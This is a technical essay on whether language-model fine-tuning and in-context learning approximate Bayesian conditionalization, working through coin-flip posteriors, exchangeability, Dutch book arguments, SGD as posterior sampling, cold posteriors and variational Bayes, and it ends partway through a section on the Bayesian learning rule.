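# Do Fine-Tuning and In-Context Learning Approximate Bayesian Conditionalization?

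## What does Bayesian conditionalization require of a learner?

Bayesian conditionalization is a rule for updating credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. When a learner finds out that a proposition E is true and finds out nothing else, its new credence in any proposition A should equal its old credence in A conditional on E.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the text it is currently processing. It can therefore learn in two ways. In fine-tuning, developers train an already trained model further on new data, which changes its weights and so affects every later use of the model. In-context learning occurs when a user puts examples or evidence into the prompt and the model's predictions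 change as a result. The weights stay the same, so the effect lasts only as long as the prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, treat in-context learning as a statistical problem in which the model receives a set of observations and forecasts new ones from the same source, without retraining.

Testing whether fine-tuning or in-context learning conditionalizes requires a way to measure the model's credences. An experimenter can use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, how often it gives an answer over repeated samples, or the number it writes when asked how confident it is. These measures can disagree, so a model could conditionalize by one and not by another.

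### Ten flips of a coin

A learner might estimate the unknown bias of a coin, where the bias is the chance of heads on any flip. The learner's prior is its distribution over the possible biases before it sees any flips. In this example the prior is uniform, written Beta(1,1), so every bias between 0 and 1 is equally credible.

Now the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. The likelihood of a bias θ is the probability of those data if the coin has that bias, which for a particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails is θ⁷(1−θ)³. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over biases after the learner has taken the data into account. Here the posterior is Beta(8,4), since each head adds one to the prior's first number and each tail adds one to its second.

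The posterior predictive is the forecast of the next observation, averaged over the posterior. For the coin, the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 2/3. For any number of flips, it is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two.

Someone who estimates the coin's bias from the observed frequency, and then treats that estimate as correct, would forecast heads with probability 7/10 after seven heads in ten flips. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe this as the standard frequentist procedure and contrast it with the Bayesian one, which averages over all the candidate models. Averaging pulls the forecast towards one half because many biases are still plausible after ten flips. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the two forecasts would be almost the same.

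The posterior also contains information that the forecast does not. A learner with the posterior Beta(8,4) has a credence of about 0.67 that the next flip lands heads, but a credence of about 0.89 that the coin favours heads.

Bayes' theorem relates probabilities that a learner holds at one time: P(A given E) equals P(A and E) divided by P(E), if P(E) is above zero. Conditionalization relates the learner's credences today to its credences tomorrow. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2018) illustrates the difference with lottery tickets. A learner's conditional credence in A given E is the price it now thinks fair for a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true, with a refund if E is false. This doesn't determine the price the learner will think fair next week. A learner could obey every law of probability on Monday and again on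 Tuesday, even if its credences changed arbitrarily in between.

### Order, exchangeability and martingales

The order of the ten flips made no difference to the posterior, which depends only on the counts. Order does affect the forecasts along the way, but not the probability of the whole sequence. Starting from the uniform prior, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of tails, heads, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Likewise, every particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails has probability 1/1,320.

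A sequence is exchangeable when its joint probability does not depend on the order of its items. Fortini and Petrone stress that, for a Bayesian, exchangeability expresses a judgement about information and need not describe the physical process. For example, someone drawing balls with replacement from an urn with a fixed but unknown mix of colours judges that the order of the draws carries no information about the mix.

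Bruno de Finetti proved that if a learner's probabilities make an infinite sequence of observations exchangeable, its forecasts are exactly those of someone who believes the observations come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, has a prior over the possible distributions, and conditionalizes on each observation. The learner need not even have the concept of a prior, which is why the theorem interests people who study neural networks. No component of a language model is labelled "prior", but if its forecasts for a sequence of examples were exchangeable, it would predict as a Bayesian with a prior would.

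There is another property that any conditionalizer has, exchangeable data or not. Take a fixed event: the twentieth flip lands heads. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the learner's credence in it is 2/3. If the eleventh flip lands heads, that credence rises to 9/13, and if tails, it falls to 8/13. The learner gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the average of its later credences is

(2/3 × 9/13) + (1/3 × 8/13) = 26/39 = 2/3,

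which is where it began. This is the martingale property: the average of a learner's later forecasts of an event, over data drawn from its own present forecasts, equals its present forecast of that event. A learner who expected its credence to rise tomorrow would have reason to raise it today.

The weights in that average are the learner's own credences. If the coin's real bias is 0.9, the learner's credence will on average rise after the next flip, even though the learner has done nothing wrong. The property is also easy to satisfy, since a learner whose credence always stays at 2/3 has it. So does one who becomes certain of heads after a head and certain of tails after a tail, because 2/3 × 1 plus 1/3 × 0 is 2/3. Both learners may well be conditionalizing, with odd priors. The first is already sure of the bias, and the second is sure that every remaining flip will match the eleventh.

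Published tests of language models usually check a stronger condition. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, call a sequence conditionally identically distributed, or c.i.d., when every future observation has the same forecast given the past. For the coin, this means that flips 11, 12 and 500 all get a forecast of 2/3. Falck and colleagues call this condition the "martingale property" because, under c.i.d., successive forecasts of the next flip also form a martingale, even though the next flip is a different event each time. A learner that expects a pattern can violate c.i.d. while its successive forecasts of a fixed event, such as the twentieth flip, still form a martingale.

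A learner might be sure that a device strictly alternates heads and tails but have no idea which comes first. After one head, its forecast of heads is 0 for flip two and 1 for flip three, so c.i.d. fails, but the learner still conditionalizes perfectly. Its credence in heads on flip three starts at 1/2 and moves to 1 or 0 with equal probability after the first flip, so its expected credence stays at 1/2. A failure of c.i.d. therefore shows that the learner is not treating the data as exchangeable, which is a real fault when the data are coin flips, but it doesn't show that the learner has failed to condition.

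The c.i.d. condition also does not guarantee that order is irrelevant. In an example from Berti and colleagues, an urn starts with one white and one red ball, and each drawn ball is returned along with one more of its colour. The forecasts of white then match the coin learner's forecasts of heads. If the second draw instead adds two balls of the drawn colour, the forecast of white is 2/5 after white then red, but 3/5 after red then white. The sequence is still c.i.d., but it is not stationary, because the probability of a run of outcomes depends on where in the sequence it starts. A sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is both stationary and c.i.d. Fortini and Petrone report that c.i.d. sequences behave more and more like exchangeable ones as observations accumulate.

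Even the forecasts of the alternating device and the altered urn are conditional probabilities under some joint distribution. Any rule that gives a forecast of the next item for every possible past determines exactly one joint distribution over whole sequences. A language model with frozen weights is such a rule, so its token probabilities after a prompt are automatically conditional on the prompt, under the distribution over texts that those probabilities define. In this sense, it is close to trivial that an in-context learner conditions some distribution on its context. The claim that this distribution suits the data, for instance by being exchangeable when the data are coin flips, is much more demanding. The claim that the credences the model states in words follow Bayes' theorem is a separate one. The trivial result doesn't extend to fine-tuning, because training replaces the forecasting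 rule itself.

### Why think the rule is rational?

The best-known argument for conditionalization uses a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets at different times that guarantees a loss. David Lewis devised the argument, Paul Teller first reported it in 1973, and Lewis published his own version in 1999. The argument assumes that a credence of 0.6 in a proposition makes 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true.

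Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in B and a conditional credence of 0.6 in A given B. Conditionalization requires the agent to move to a credence of 0.6 in A on learning B, but the agent plans to move to 0.4. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the agent two bets. The first costs $0.60, pays $1 if A and B are both true, and refunds the price if B is false. The second costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if B is true. If B turns out to be true, the bookmaker buys back the first bet at the agent's new price of $0.40.

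| Transaction | If B is true | If B is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the conditional bet on A | −0.60 | 0 (refund) |
| Agent buys the side bet on B | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Agent sells back the bet on A | +0.40 | no sale |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent no longer holds the ticket on A by the end, so whether A is true makes no difference. The agent considered each price fair at the time. Without the side bet, the conditional bet and its resale lose $0.20 if B is true and nothing if it is false. The side bet makes the loss the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general formula for this loss, which is the gap between the two credences times the credence in B, here 0.2 × 0.5, or $0.10. If the agent's planned credence were too high instead, the bookmaker would reverse every bet. Brian Skyrms showed the converse, that an agent who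 follows the rule is safe from such a scheme.

This argument proves less than it seems to. The bookmaker has to sell the first bets before anyone knows whether B is true, and by then has to know which way the agent will depart from the rule. Bas van Fraassen objected that the argument therefore works only against an agent who has planned in advance to depart from the rule. Fuchs and Schack give the analogy of an investor who buys shares at $20 and sells them the next day at $18. Selling was not foolish if the investor simply came to see the market differently, but buying at $20 would have been foolish if the investor was already certain of valuing the shares at $18 the next day.

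Fuchs and Schack also describe a case in which violating conditionalization seems reasonable. A physicist with an exchangeable prior records the polarization of 4,000 photons as binary digits. Zeros and ones turn up about equally often, so conditionalization gives a probability near 1/2 for each value of the next digit. Then the physicist notices that the string matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π. Continuing to bet at even odds would be perverse, and Fuchs and Schack argue that jumping to a probability of 0.99 for the next digit of π need not be incoherent, since the physicist never planned to do so. I draw a further conclusion that matters for machines. An exchangeable prior gives every ordering of the same data equal probability, so a learner that starts with one cannot learn a pattern in the order, however much data it correctly conditions on.

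An agent can also depart from conditionalization at random without giving a bookmaker a guaranteed profit. Suppose conditionalization requires a credence of 0.6 in A after learning B, but the agent will instead toss a private coin and adopt either 0.5 or 0.7. The two average to 0.6, and no set of bets guarantees a loss. This is relevant to neural networks because their training usually involves random choices. Whether norms of this sort apply to changes in a network's weights at all is a separate question.

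A second argument for conditionalization appeals to accuracy instead of money. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, assign an epistemic utility to each set of credences in each possible state of the world, and prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. In the same example, let the penalty for a credence be the square of its distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The agent currently thinks that, if B is true, A has a probability of 0.6. A later credence of 0.6 therefore has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while the planned credence of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.28. The coin-tosser, whom the bookmaker could not exploit, also does worse than the conditionalizer, with an expected penalty of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands.

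This argument still evaluates plans, and it does so using expectations calculated from the prior. A learner with a terrible prior will therefore expect to do best by conditionalizing, and may be badly wrong. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Briggs and Pettigrew, 2018) removes this dependence on the prior's expectations by showing that, for any prior paired with a definite plan that breaks the rule, some other pair is more accurate in total however the world turns out. Both arguments also assume that the evidence is one proposition from a list of exclusive alternatives, and that the learner becomes certain of it. Experience often doesn't provide that certainty. In Richard Jeffrey's example, a glimpse of something in a dim room shifts one's credences about its colour without making any colour certain.

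### What "approximates" could mean

No practical system performs exact Bayesian inference on a problem as large as language, so the interesting claims are all about approximation. The Dutch book argument is of little help in assessing them. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, objects that such arguments divide reasoning into rational and irrational and count every approximation as irrational, however good it is. Farquhar prefers to judge an approximation by how well it performs in tasks that call for Bayesian behaviour, such as learning from data that arrive in stages. The squared penalty, unlike the Dutch book argument, does reflect the size of the error. Missing the conditional credence by 0.2 raises the expected penalty by 0.04, and missing it by 0.02 raises it by only 0.0004.

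In one sense, a learner approximates conditionalization if its predictions are close to the posterior predictive, however it arrives at them. Whether a learner meets this standard can depend heavily on the range of data considered. Someone who forecasts with the raw frequency of heads is off by only 0.03 after the ten flips. But after a single flip that landed heads, the same person forecasts heads with certainty, while the Bayesian forecast is 2/3.

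A much stronger claim is that the learner carries out the Bayesian computation internally. One machine might store a thousand candidate biases for a coin and reweight them after every flip, while another only counts heads and flips and forecasts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Their forecasts are practically identical, but only the first machine contains anything that looks like a posterior. The second machine's forecasts still imply one. If it starts from 7 heads in 10 flips and repeatedly generates long runs of future flips, updating its counts after each flip, the long-run frequency of heads will exceed one half in about 89 percent of the runs, the same figure as before. Forecasts can therefore show which posterior a learner behaves as if it had, but not how the learner works internally.

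*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) shows when a learner's changes in credence could come from conditioning on evidence that an observer cannot describe. It discusses Skyrms's example of an automaton whose credences shift in ways that match no proposition its engineer can express, though it may be conditioning on a proposition in its machine language. Building on a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, Huttegger proves that the shifts can be explained this way exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. If a learner's credence in heads on the twentieth flip would rise from 2/3 however the eleventh flip landed, the prior could not be such an average, so no hidden evidence could explain the shift. When the prior is such an average, conditioning is a possible explanation of the behaviour, but showing that it is the right one requires evidence about the mechanism.

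The weakest claim is that a learner's forecasts agree with the Bayesian answer on average. Suppose that developers train many copies of a network on the ten flips, with different random seeds, and that half of the copies give heads a probability of 1/2 and half give it 5/6. The average is 2/3, which is exactly the posterior predictive, although no copy makes that forecast. Similarly, a model's forecast may change a lot when an experimenter shuffles the examples in its prompt, even if the mean over all the shuffles is close to the Bayesian answer. An experimenter who averages over copies or shuffles gets a good approximation to conditionalization, but a user who asks one copy one question gets a forecast that is off by 1/6.

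## When does stochastic gradient descent compute a Bayesian posterior?

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant. At each step, the algorithm measures the network's error on a small random batch of data, computes the gradient (the slope of that error with respect to each weight), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One version of this procedure gives exactly the Bayesian answer for the coin, even though no prior or posterior appears in it.

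Let p be the learner's forecast of heads after n flips, starting from the uniform prior, and let x be 1 if the next flip lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Conditionalization changes the forecast to

p + (x − p)/(n + 3).

The squared error ½(x − p)² has slope −(x − p), so this is a single gradient step with step size 1/(n + 3). After 7 heads in 10 flips, p is 2/3, and another head adds 1/3 × 1/13, which gives 9/13, as in the earlier example. The step size has to shrink because each new flip is a smaller share of the total evidence.

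If the step size instead stays at 0.1, each flip counts for 10 percent less than the one after it, so old evidence fades and the order of the flips matters. With a fair coin, the forecast keeps fluctuating around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however many flips the learner sees, while the Bayesian forecast converges.

### From one coin to many weights

The correspondence extends to linear regression, in which a learner predicts a number y from a list of inputs x as the weighted sum w·x. Assume that the noise in y is Gaussian with variance σ², and that the prior for each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². The posterior is then Gaussian too. Its mean is a vector m, and its covariance matrix P records how uncertain each weight still is and how those uncertainties are related. When a new pair (x, y) arrives, the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a Gaussian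 posterior, changes the mean to

m + P x (y − m·x)/(xᵀP x + σ²)

and then shrinks P. Since x(y − m·x) is the downhill direction of the squared error, the filter is also taking a gradient step, but with a matrix in place of a single step size. It moves the weights a long way in directions about which the data have revealed little, and hardly at all in directions that the data have already pinned down. Plain SGD uses the same step size in every direction. To copy the filter exactly, it would have to store P, which for a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries.

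Gradient descent can find the posterior mean without P if it has all the data at once. The mean is the weight vector w that minimizes the sum of squared errors plus σ²/τ² times the squared length of w. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and people who train networks call the penalty weight decay. Stopping early has a similar effect without any penalty. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after t steps of size η approximates the ridge solution with 1/(ηt) in place of σ²/τ², but only loosely. In a direction whose curvature is 1/(ηt), early stopping covers 63 percent of the distance from zero to the best-fitting weight, while ridge regression covers 50 percent.

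Both methods return the centre of the posterior and discard its width. SGD can recover the width if the user adds randomness explicitly. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) does this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. It draws a random function from the prior and uses SGD to fit a correction that reconciles the function with the data, so each repetition gives a new approximate posterior sample. The predictions are very close to the exact ones, and the remaining errors are concentrated at the borders of regions where data are dense. Here SGD is a solver inside a Bayesian method, whereas the more surprising claim is that ordinary SGD samples from a posterior by itself.

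### Using the noise in the batches

The best-known version of that claim comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Their loss is the negative log posterior divided by the number of examples, N, so its minimum is the most probable weight vector. SGD with a constant step size ε and batches of S examples moves towards a minimum and then keeps fluctuating around it. After long enough, the weights are a random draw from a stable, or stationary, distribution. Mandt and colleagues ask how to choose ε so that this distribution resembles the posterior.

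To calculate the distribution they make four assumptions. The error in each batch gradient is Gaussian, with covariance C/S, which the central limit theorem makes plausible for an average over many random examples. C is constant throughout the region where the weights jitter. The steps are small enough to treat the path as continuous in time. Finally, the loss in that region is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix A, and it curves upwards in every direction. If θ is the displacement of the weights from the minimum, it then follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which also describes a particle that a spring pulls towards a point while random kicks knock it about:

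dθ = −εAθ dt + (ε/√S) B dW,

where dW is the random kick and BBᵀ = C. The stationary distribution is Gaussian, and its covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C.

For a single weight this gives a variance of εC/(2SA), so large steps and noisy gradients widen the jitter, and large batches and steep bowls narrow it. The posterior in the same bowl is also Gaussian, with covariance (NA)⁻¹. Mandt and colleagues choose the step size that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from one to the other, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical. The answer is

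ε* = 2SD/(N × trace of C),

where D is the number of weights and the trace is the total variance of the gradient noise over all of them.

The formula works well for the coin. For 700 heads in 1,000 flips, with a batch of one flip and the negative log probability of that flip as the loss, A and C are both 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.8, and the best step size is 0.00042. The estimated bias then jitters around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.0145, which matches the true posterior's to three significant figures. Steps ten times as large would make the jitter as wide as the posterior after 100 flips, and steps ten times smaller would make it as narrow as the posterior after 10,000. The step size therefore determines how many flips' worth of evidence the jitter reflects.

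With many weights, a single step size can match the posterior's overall scale and still get its shape wrong. If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, C equals A, and the equation for Σ makes the jitter equally wide in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. Mandt and colleagues show that replacing ε with the matrix (2S/N)C⁻¹ gives the exact posterior under their assumptions. The Kalman filter likewise uses a matrix where plain SGD uses a number. In their tests, the matrix cut the KL divergence from 18.7 to 0.7 on a wine-rating dataset with 11 features, and from 1,000.9 to 1.8 on a protein dataset with 8 features. These are small regression problems, and the full matrix is impractical for a large network.

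The assumptions also fit deep networks poorly. Developers usually reduce the step size as training proceeds, so the jitter dies away and the weights settle near a point. There may also be no bowl. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes network posteriors as highly degenerate, meaning that many changes to the weights leave the posterior density the same. Along those directions, no upward curve pulls the weights back. *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) addresses a related difficulty in linear problems, where the data carry no information about some directions. Unlike ordinary SGD, its method draws the components in those directions directly from the prior and tunes the step size for the rest.

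### Noise by design

Langevin sampling adds its own noise to the updates, so it does not depend on the batches for randomness. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) credits the minibatch version to Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh (2011). Each update moves the weights downhill on the negative log posterior by ε/2 times the gradient, then adds Gaussian noise with variance ε. As ε shrinks, the standard deviation of the added noise falls in proportion to √ε, while that of the batch noise falls in proportion to ε. The added noise therefore comes to dominate, and the distribution of the weights approaches the exact posterior. If ε stays fixed, a bias remains, and in the analysis by Mandt and colleagues the resulting distribution is too wide.

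The amount of added noise sets the temperature, T. Langevin sampling visits each weight vector in proportion to its posterior density raised to the power 1/T, so it samples from the posterior itself when T is 1. When T is 0.1, every data point counts ten times, and as T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a noise scale for SGD of about εN/B, where ε is the learning rate, N is the training set size, and B is the batch size. If the noise were equally strong in all directions and did not change as the weights moved, SGD would amount to Langevin sampling at a temperature proportional to this scale. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and found that the batch size with the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate, over two orders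 of magnitude. This is good evidence that the noise scale matters for accuracy, but weak evidence that SGD computes a Bayesian posterior, because the best noise scale for accuracy need not correspond to a temperature of 1.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still treats SGD as a sampler whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. But *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that Langevin updates use independent Gaussian noise, whereas the batch noise in SGD is structured.

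Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the gradient noise in small image-recognition networks. They found that nearly all of it lay in a tiny fraction of the possible directions, with a covariance matrix whose rank was only about 1 percent of its dimension. They prove, under their own assumptions, that the stationary distribution of SGD still has the form of a posterior with a uniform prior, but for a different loss from the one the developer chose. The two losses are the same only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions. With any other noise, the weights need not jitter around a minimum, and their most likely paths are closed loops. When Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes through the data, its weights showed slow periodic movements that purely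 random jitter would not produce.

Removing the noise does not restore the correspondence either. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training with no noise can give a different result from the one a Langevin sampler approaches as its noise goes to zero. Without noise, the weights can stay trapped in one region forever, while a sampler with even a little noise will eventually reach the other regions.

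### Counting where training ends up

Many different weight vectors produce the same predictions. SGD could therefore miss the posterior over weights and still match the posterior over functions, which is what a user of the network would care about. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this directly. (The full title supplies an answer: "Well, almost.")

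In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They counted each way of labelling 100 test images as a different function, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions fitted the training data perfectly. To estimate the probability of each function under SGD, they trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling occurred. To estimate the posterior probabilities, they replaced the network with the Gaussian process that it approaches as its layers become infinitely wide, conditioned that process on the training data, and drew a million samples.

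The two sets of frequencies were close. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is a small difference given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for other network designs, for pictures of clothing and for film reviews.

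In the same experiments, errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the agreement over hundreds of functions may largely be agreement about how often a network mislabels each of a few ambiguous digits. The method also reduces every output to a yes or no, so it can't be used to tell whether any single network is as uncertain as the posterior.

The agreement also has limits. The average test error of networks trained with Adam, a related algorithm, rose from 1.13 percent with batches of 32 to 2.67 percent with batches of 512. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so these runs cannot all have sampled from it. The gap was larger when the experimenters randomized 20 percent of the training labels. The posterior samples then averaged 5.8 percent error, and the trained networks averaged 13.4 percent. Functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 percent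 of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs.

Mingard and colleagues explain both the success and the failure by the volume of weight space that each function occupies. These volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, so a search from a random starting point is likely to end in one of the very large regions, whatever the details of the search. With random labels, the volumes differ less, so those details matter more. The explanation is heuristic, but it does not require SGD to reach a stationary distribution, and training rarely runs long enough for that to happen.

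The result probably does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. In these experiments, the random starting weights served as draws from the prior. Fine-tuning normally starts every run from the same pretrained weights, so the runs differ mainly in their random choice of batches.

### Cold posteriors

So far the posterior has been the standard for judging SGD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned that standard. They used a careful form of Langevin sampling to draw many weight vectors from the posteriors of two networks, one that classified small photographs and one that judged whether film reviews were positive. At a temperature of 1, the averaged predictions from these samples were worse than the predictions of a single network trained with SGD, but lowering the temperature improved them. The image network did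 best at temperatures below 0.1 and stayed ahead of SGD even at 0.0001.

A cold posterior overcounts the evidence. For the coin, a temperature of 0.1 turns 7 heads in 10 flips into 70 heads in 100 and moves the forecast from 0.667 to 0.696. If overcounting improves predictions, something must be wrong with the sampling, the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues found little fault with the sampling. Its results matched those of an exact method on problems small enough to run both, and changing the batch size did not remove the effect. Their tests of the likelihood were less conclusive. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because random networks drawn from it tended to put almost every image into the same few classes. But no change in the prior's variance fixed the problem, and they did not settle on a cause.

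Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reached a different conclusion using far more computing power. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that computes each gradient on the full dataset and converges on the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Their image experiment used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At a temperature of 1, HMC's averaged predictions were right on 89.6 percent of test images, against 83.4 percent for a single SGD network and 88.5 percent for an average of 50 such networks. On the film reviews, a temperature of 1 gave better accuracy than any other they tried.

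They trace the earlier result largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Augmentation in effect gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, and a lower temperature may correct for this. The explanation is persuasive for the images but doesn't cover the film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues found the effect without such techniques. There the two teams used different samplers and priors (Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/40, and Wenzel and colleagues used 1), and either difference might be responsible.

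The question remains open. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that augmentation does not account for the effect in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect in reinforcement learning, where agents playing simplified Atari games scored higher at lower temperatures. The paper also cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictive performance under conditions that include a large sample. If so, the dispute matters most when data are scarce relative to the model, as they often are in fine-tuning.

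Neither side's results imply that SGD computes the posterior. Ordinary training with a shrinking step size moves toward a single well-fitting weight vector, which is close to the zero-temperature extreme. If Wenzel and colleagues are right, SGD may predict well partly because it departs from the posterior. If Izmailov and colleagues are right, the departure reduces accuracy, at least on familiar data. On artificially corrupted images, however, their HMC average was only 70.9 percent accurate, about the same as one SGD network and well below the 77.0 percent of the 50-network average. Even a faithful posterior can predict poorly when the model does not suit the data.

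### One draw and the whole posterior

Even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, one training run would produce only one sample. The coin's posterior, Beta(8,4), has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a learner that forecasts with one draw can be far from that mean. One draw also can't represent the posterior's credence of 0.89 that the coin favours heads, because it is a single bias, either above or below one half.

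The HMC samples show the same thing in a real network. For some test images, the probability of the correct label swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. Each sample's prediction was highly confident, and the uncertainty appeared only in the average. Izmailov and colleagues also measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced the averaged HMC predictions. The table shows how often each method's top answer matched HMC's and how far its probabilities differed from HMC's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

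| Source of the predictions | Same top answer as HMC | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Average of Langevin samples | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| A separate run of HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 |

Averaging 50 SGD networks closes about two thirds of the gap in predicted probabilities between one network and a separate run of HMC, so much of a single network's error comes from not averaging over several networks. The average also does about as well as Langevin sampling, although SGD was not designed as a sampling method. HMC is an imperfect reference because its separate runs, though they agreed well on most predictions, had not fully explored the space of weights.

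Researchers who want a posterior therefore use a training run as a starting point. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes a two-stage approach in which SGD or a similar optimizer first finds several good weight vectors, and a separate sampler then explores the region around each. This kind of sampling takes a lot of computation. Mandt and colleagues argue that, even under favourable assumptions, a method that uses only batch gradients cannot produce more than one independent posterior sample per pass through the data.

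The difference between a sample and a posterior also matters when more data arrive. A forecast of 2/3 could rest on 7 heads in 10 flips or on a single flip that landed heads. After another head, conditionalization moves the first forecast to 9/13, or 0.69, and the second to 3/4. A learner that has stored only 2/3 cannot tell which change is right, because the correct step size depends on how much evidence it has already seen. A pretrained weight vector likewise doesn't record how firmly the earlier data support each weight. When developers fine-tune it, the learning rate they choose takes the place of that information. Training methods that keep a distribution over the weights are meant to supply it.

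## Does variational training turn optimization into Bayesian updating?

Ordinary training keeps one weight vector, while variational inference keeps a distribution q over the weights θ. The learner gives every candidate distribution a score,

L(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p₀),

and looks for the candidate with the highest one. Here D is the data and p₀ is the prior. The first term is the log likelihood of the data, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second is the KL divergence of q from the prior, so moving away from the prior raises the score only if the fit improves by more.

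Bayes' theorem makes p(D | θ) p₀(θ) equal to p(D) times the posterior p(θ | D). Substituting this into the score gives

L(q) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)).

The term log p(D) is the same for every candidate q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the posterior, so, among all possible distributions, the posterior alone has the highest score. Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, credits this result to Arnold Zellner (1988). Conditionalization is therefore the solution to an optimization problem.

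For 7 heads in 10 flips, three candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Fit | Divergence from prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), the prior | −10.00 | 0 | −10.00 |
| Beta(8,4), the posterior | −6.55 | 0.64 | −7.19 |
| Beta(71,31), as if after 70 heads in 100 | −6.16 | 1.68 | −7.84 |

The best score, −7.19, is the logarithm of 1/1,320, the probability the learner assigned to this sequence before the first flip. A point mass on a bias of 0.7 would fit the data best, but its divergence from the prior is infinite.

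The result assumes that the search covers every distribution and finds the optimum, which is infeasible for a large network. It also assumes that the first term is a log likelihood. With any other loss, the optimum is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). Statisticians call this a generalized posterior, and it need not match anyone's conditional credences.

### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, restrict the candidates to a simple family and climb the score by natural gradients. An ordinary gradient method measures a step by how far the parameters move, and a natural-gradient method measures it by how much the distribution changes. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 barely changes a distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but changes one with a standard deviation of 0.01 almost completely. For exponential families, which include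 the Gaussian and the Beta, the rule is

λ ← (1 − ρ)λ + ρg,

where λ holds the family's natural parameters, ρ is the step size, and g is the natural gradient of the average of log p(D | θ)p₀(θ) under the current q.

For the coin, λ is in effect the pair of numbers in the Beta distribution, and g is (8,4) wherever the search starts. A single step with ρ = 1 therefore reaches the posterior, Beta(8,4). Khan proves that this happens in every conjugate model, where the prior and posterior belong to the same family. With ρ = 1/2, the learner moves from Beta(1,1) to Beta(4.5,2.5), then to Beta(6.25,3.25), and continues to approach Beta(8,4).

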